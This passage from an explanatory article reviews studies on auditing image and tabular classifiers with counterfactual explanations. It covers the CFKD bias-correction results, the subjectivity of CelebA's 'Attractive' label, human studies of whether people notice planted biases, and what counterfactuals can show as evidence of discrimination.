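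The number of changed attributes has a similar weakness. A low number may mean that the classifier uses few attributes, that the generator can't change the others, or that the search stopped at the first one that worked. In the earlier test on "Young", Progressive Exaggeration changed the fewest attributes and also had the lowest share of non-trivial explanations. A high number isn't a reliable sign of quality either, because entanglement and detector errors both increase it. An auditor can tell these cases apart only by checking whether the number falls for an unbiased classifier with the same generator and detector.

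### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender compare methods for correcting biased classifiers rather than explaining them, but one of these methods, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), depends on both a generator and a detector. In their experiments, the generator learned from the biased data and the detector from balanced data, so the results indicate how useful counterfactuals can be when only the generator may be biased.

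CFKD uses the teacher described in the previous section and adds to the training data only the counterfactuals whose new label the teacher rejects. The study tested it on nine versions of five image datasets. In one version, the label was blond hair, and 98% of the blond people were women while 98% of the others were men. Its 800 training images therefore included only eight blond men and eight women with other hair colours.

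The main measure was average accuracy over the four combinations of label and attribute. CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine cases and the second highest in two. On the blond-hair data it raised the average from 72.7% to 79.1%, while no other method exceeded 74.5%. In a second version, where people without blond hair were half men and half women, CFKD raised it from 76.2% to 87.2%, and the next best method reached 78.6%. A generator trained on biased photographs can thus still produce useful counterfactuals. But some bias remained, since accuracy on the worst combination was only 52.1% in the first version and 67.9% in the second.

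CFKD failed in the ninth case, which was detecting cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, where the colour of an image showed which hospital it came from. Average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, but accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

These results assume a teacher without the classifier's bias. Suppose the program turns a dark-haired man into a dark-haired woman, and the classifier now predicts "blond". An unbiased teacher rejects the new label, and the picture becomes a useful training example. A teacher that also associates blond hair with women would accept the label, so CFKD would treat the change as correct and discard the picture. The study's final model is chosen by the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts, which could be high with a biased teacher because both models make the same mistake.

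The automatic group-labeling tool mentioned earlier clusters heatmaps that mark the pixels a classifier used. It produced no usable labels for gender in the blond-hair data. Delzer and Bender point out that gender shows in many features at once, including hairstyle, chin, eyebrows and makeup, so the heatmaps don't separate into clear clusters as they do for a watermark. Where the tool did work, it sometimes needed so much tuning that they doubt someone could have found the shortcut without already knowing about it.

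Small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better than another. The study corrected only one classifier for each version of the data, and in most versions the validation set had two images from each rare combination. Some methods even did better with the tool's imperfect group labels than with the correct ones.

The unbiased teacher is the hardest part to reproduce. An auditor with enough balanced data to train one could use the same data to train a better classifier directly. A human expert could have replaced the teacher, but would have had to judge four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, or 4,000 pictures for a single classifier.

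## What readers may conclude about labels and attributes

Even when the generator and the detector work well, the result still has to be interpreted. Suppose a classifier stops labelling a face "attractive" as the face is made to look older and more like a man's. A reader could take this as a finding about the classifier, the people who labelled its training photographs, or attractiveness itself, and each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

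### The label "Attractive"

Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention*, made pictures of this kind for several CelebA classifiers. An autoencoder compresses the list of numbers in one of the classifier's last layers into a binary code, and flipping the code changes the list. A generator then draws one face from the original list and another from the changed one. For "Attractive", flipping the code changed the prediction in 97% of cases.

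Three of the people the classifier labelled attractive differed in age, skin colour and sex, but the first picture for each showed a young woman. After the label flipped, the pictures showed older faces. Gat and colleagues conclude that the classifier associates young women with the "attractive" label and the features of older men with the opposite label.

The layer keeps mainly the information the classifier needs for its label, so the generator has to fill in the rest of each picture, and the results are not portraits of the three people. The generator will tend to add whatever was common among training faces with similar codes. If most of those faces were young women, it could produce a young woman even if the classifier had used only the lighting. To reduce this risk, Gat and colleagues reward the generator during training for drawing on the same information as the classifier. They also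 edited the apparent age of real photographs, which moved one person's score from 0.28 to 0.51 and another's from 0.60 to 0.40. They show only age edits for this label, so these examples do not confirm the link with gender.

Gat and colleagues say that the link may come from the way people annotated CelebA, from the photographs themselves, or from both. The label counts alone cannot settle this. Suppose the labellers mark 80% of professionally lit photographs as attractive and 30% of all others, whoever is in them. If 80% of the women's photographs and 30% of the men's are professionally lit, 70% of the women and 45% of the men receive the label. Labellers who ignored the lighting and favoured women could produce the same percentages. An auditor could tell the cases apart by comparing photographs of men and women with similar lighting, where the gap would remain only if the labellers favoured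 women.

People also disagree about who is attractive. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, two annotators independently labelled 1,000 CelebA images. They disagreed about eyeglasses in 3 images and about "Attractive" in 377. If they had each chosen labels by tossing a coin, they would have disagreed in about 500.

The classifier that Gat and colleagues trained matched CelebA's "Attractive" label 79% of the time, while the two annotators matched each other 62% of the time. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different tests, but it suggests that a network can learn to match the taste of one group of labellers more closely than another person would. Its accuracy then measures how well it predicts those labellers' judgements.

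Annotators can agree with each other even when the dataset's labels are wrong. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that its two annotators agreed at least 95% of the time on "No Beard" and "Mouth Slightly Open", but that CelebA's own labels for these attributes contain many errors. Even when annotators agree, a label based on appearance is still a judgement, not a fact about the person. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classifies "Attractive" as subjective, "Young" as semi-subjective, and "Smiling" and "Male" as objective, but even "Male" records only a stranger's impression of the person.

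If labellers overlooked women's smiles, an auditor can recommend that somebody look at the photographs again and correct the labels. "Attractive" has no correct answer. A developer can ask a wider range of people, or make the label equally common among men and women, but either choice replaces one standard with another. Gat and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether a link between age and attractiveness counts as a bias.

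### Five things that share one name

Denton and colleagues distinguish five ways in which an attribute appears in an audit. For "Young" they are:

- **Annotation:** the yes-or-no mark that a labeller gave the photograph.
- **Latent direction:** the direction in the generator's latent space that separates faces with the mark from faces without it.
- **Perception:** what people report seeing when they look at a face or compare two versions of it.
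- **Concept:** what people understand by youth, including what they associate with it and what they believe causes it.
- **Learned feature:** whatever the classifier picked up from its training data and responds to.

If an auditor moves a face along the latent direction and the smile score changes, the auditor has observed a connection between the direction and a learned feature. To write "the classifier relies on age", the auditor must also assume that people see a change in age and little else, and that this change is what they mean by age. For example, the edited faces may differ in hair colour as well as wrinkles. These assumptions are easy to miss because the same word, "young", is used throughout.

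The annotation also splits a gradual trait into two categories. Denton and colleagues note that this is true of almost every attribute in CelebA except accessories such as hats and earrings. The boundary between the categories depends on the labellers and their instructions, and so does a direction learned from the labels. An auditor who used another dataset's "young" label might get a different direction and a different result for the same classifier.

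A more careful report would name the edit and describe what raters saw: "Moving faces along a direction fitted to CelebA's 'Young' label raised the smile score, and raters saw changes in skin and hair." This wording is clumsier than "the classifier relies on age", but another auditor could check it.

### One picture, several claims

Suppose the picture at the start of this section is accurate, and the face becomes older and more masculine as it loses the label "Attractive". The table lists some conclusions a reader might draw and what else each would require.

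| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The classifier relies on signs of age and gender. | Tests that rule out the generator and the detector as the cause |
| The labellers marked young women as attractive more often than older men. | A count of the labels, which needs no counterfactual |
| The labellers applied different standards to men and women. | Labels for men and women in comparable photographs |
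| The classifier learned its reliance from these labels. | Retraining on altered labels or a different sample |
| Young women are more attractive than older men. | No audit of the classifier can supply it |

The claims can also be true or false independently. A classifier can ignore a correlation in its labels or use an attribute that does not correlate with them, as with the noses in CelebA. A reader who infers from the picture what the labellers did may therefore be wrong, even if the picture represents the classifier perfectly.

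Lang and Mosseri (2022), in *Introducing StylEx*, give a similar warning about StylEx, the method that ranks a generator's style coordinates by their effect on a classifier. They write that it "explains a classifier, not reality." If StylEx finds that a certain change to the eyebrows makes a classifier label a face as younger, it doesn't follow that younger people have such eyebrows, because the classifier may have learned the link from an unusual set of photographs. Lang and Mosseri see this focus on the classifier as a benefit, because it can expose a bias in the training data that developers could then offset with additional examples.

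The warning matters more when researchers want to learn about the world. *Explaining in Style* used retinal photographs to show that StylEx can find known signs of disease, and later medical work used the method to suggest new hypotheses. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review of such applications, cautions that the method does not establish causes and that social and cultural factors can complicate its results. For example, if a classifier predicts a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye, a feature that StylEx finds could reflect anatomy, makeup or the clinic where the patient was examined, so researchers have to test it in new patients.

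Delzer and Bender call a counterfactual for a smile classifier "true" if it changes the smile and "false" if it changes something else. But if the classifier relies on that other feature, the "false" counterfactual still describes the classifier accurately, and an auditor would want to see it.

### Whether people notice the bias

The gradual change from a woman's face to a man's is useful only if the viewer notices it. When Singla and colleagues tested this with the gender-biased smile classifier, the crowd workers mostly reported only a changing smile. They judged 200 series of pictures for this classifier and 200 for an unbiased one, with eight votes per series. The majority chose "smile and gender" for 25 of the biased classifier's series, or 12.5%.

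The study's high accuracy figure came from scoring "smile" as correct for both classifiers. If "smile and gender" had been the correct answer for the biased classifier, the average would have been 56%, while a person who always answered "smile" would have scored 50%.

That alternative scoring would not be entirely fair either, because gender did not change in every series. According to the study's gender detector, it changed in 12% of the faces that gained a smile and 35% of those that lost one. The workers noticed at most about a third of the changes if gender changed in 35% of the series they saw, but they may have noticed nearly all of them if it changed in only 12%. Singla and colleagues argue that the workers detected the bias about as often as the detector did, but the workers and the detector may have picked out different faces.

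Agreement among the workers was also low. Their kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was only 0.09 for the biased classifier. This is not strong evidence that they were confused, since kappa tends to be low when almost everyone gives the same answer. It was 0.02 for the unbiased classifier, even though the majority answered "smile" every time. The question also mentioned gender, which is a more serious problem because an auditor who looks at the pictures without that hint may notice less.

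Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, criticise tasks that only ask people what is changing in a series of pictures. Such tasks show whether people can read the explanation, but not what they have learned about the classifier. Their study used computer-drawn animals made of blocks, with two species, Peeky and Stretchy, distinguished by the position of their legs. The researchers also planted correlations between species and both colour and block shape. When the legs were hard to judge, Peekies were more often blue and Stretchies more often red. Background and posture were unrelated to species.

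Colour and shape occupy the same part of the picture, much as the signs of race and gender overlap in a face. Participants watched tutorial videos, saw one type of explanation and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. One group saw counterfactuals, and another saw a grid of 50 ordinary pictures sorted by the classifier's score. The table shows how many people in each group judged each attribute correctly.

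| Attribute | Relevant to the classifier | Counterfactuals | Sorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Colour | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | No | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals did help people find the colour bias, the closest equivalent to reliance on a protected attribute, but they also led more people to suspect the background. In the counterfactuals, the background changed about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing the background change, 12 concluded that the background mattered.

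Those 12 were partly right, since changing only the background flipped the prediction in 2.6% of cases, compared with 3.9% for block shape and 7.1% for colour. The researchers counted the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction. The participants could not have known this from the pictures, and an auditor who looks only at counterfactuals of faces has the same problem.

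People did much better here than in the smile study, but they had been trained, had a list of attributes to consider, and saw unfamiliar animals about which they had no prior beliefs. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes a test that was closer to an auditor's situation because the researchers warned only some of the 200 participants that the model might use misleading signals. The test covered heatmaps and other types of explanation, but not counterfactuals. A similar test with counterfactual images of faces would show how many people notice a change of gender without being told to look for it.

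Readers may consider a model fit for use even when they know it is biased, as participants did in pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues.

### From the model's prediction to the world

People can also infer too much from an explanation. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, tested whether counterfactuals lead people to mistake the factors an AI system uses for causes in the world. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The experiment covered nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive clothes and an office plant.

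A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also received a counterfactual for every factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then answered two main questions on a scale from 0 to 100. One, whether people with the factor tend to earn more, measured belief in a correlation. The other, whether Tom should acquire the factor in the hope of earning more, measured belief in a cause.

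People who saw counterfactuals gave higher answers to the question about advice than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Their answers about who earns more were not significantly higher than those of people who saw only the prediction. So they were more willing to recommend the office plant without being more convinced that plant owners earn more. The exceptions were an advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sectors, where people already believed in a causal effect.

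The second experiment, with 271 people, tested a correction. Half the participants read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause it. For those who saw counterfactuals, the note added that the explanations describe these correlations, not actual causes. With the note, this group was significantly less willing to recommend the factors (p = 0.01) and no longer differed significantly from people who had seen only the prediction. But in this experiment the prediction alone raised willingness above the control group's level, so the note removed the extra effect of the counterfactuals without necessarily restoring people's original beliefs.

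The note could also be more precise. A counterfactual does describe a cause, because changing the input changes the system's output. Readers go wrong if they assume that Tom's salary would change along with the prediction. A note for the smile classifier might read, "Making this face look more like a man's raises the classifier's score. This does not show that men smile more." Participants in these experiments did not see a protected attribute, so it is unclear whether such a note would help with gender or race. Tešić and Hahn also measured beliefs only immediately afterwards.

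Readers may also misunderstand the model itself. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), seven participants assumed that the features in the smallest counterfactual change were the most important ones for the original prediction. In the two-feature example, this assumption fails for an unsmiling man at (−1, 1). His score is only 0.31 above the boundary, so a slight change to either feature flips the prediction. If the search may change just one feature, which one it changes depends on how it measures distance. Some participants also assumed that a pattern they saw for one applicant would hold for others. An auditor who sees one woman's face turn into a man's could likewise wrongly assume that the same pattern holds for all women.

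*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who follows the advice in a counterfactual but is two years older when she applies again. If the model is complex, the same change may no longer bring approval. The paper proposes also stating where the explanation holds, such as the range of ages, salaries and account balances for which about $10,000 more in savings would lead to a loan. An audit could similarly state which faces had a different prediction when the gender was changed.

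*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared several types of explanation and did not confirm earlier findings that ordinary counterfactuals improve people's understanding of a system or their trust in it.

### Evidence of discrimination

Someone refused a loan may want to use a counterfactual as evidence. As the law-school example showed, a counterfactual that changes the applicant's race is evidence that race influenced the decision, but race may still have mattered even if the counterfactual doesn't change it.

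When a counterfactual changes a protected attribute, the strength of the evidence that the classifier relies on that attribute depends on how the program searches. Wachter and colleagues penalise every change to the input, so a successful search for the closest profile would change an applicant's race only if doing so affected the score. Otherwise, changing race back would bring the profile closer to the original without altering the prediction. A face generator that alters gender whenever it alters a smile may change gender even if the classifier does not rely on it.

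When the data is tabular, an auditor can test the effect of a protected attribute directly. In the law-school example, a Black student with an entrance exam score of 28 would have had an average predicted grade with a score of 33.5 and race recorded as white. Running the classifier again with the score of 33.5 and the student's original race would show how much of the improvement came from race.

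A protected attribute's influence alone does not prove unlawful discrimination. Wachter and colleagues note that using such an attribute may sometimes be justified, and refer to work on disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) in American law. Goethals and colleagues note that some countries' laws require no causal link to the attribute, so discrimination can be unlawful even without this influence. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model can be built to look fair to auditors who use counterfactual explanations.

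Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do. A counterfactual can show that race affected one student's predicted grade, but a claim about students in general needs many cases and a comparison between groups.

The law on explanations has also changed since 2017, when they argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* cites Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which in certain circumstances entitles a person such as a loan applicant to a clear and meaningful explanation. But a right to an explanation is not a rule about what counts as proof of discrimination. The law that applies to the particular decision determines how much weight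 a counterfactual carries and what could justify the influence it reveals.
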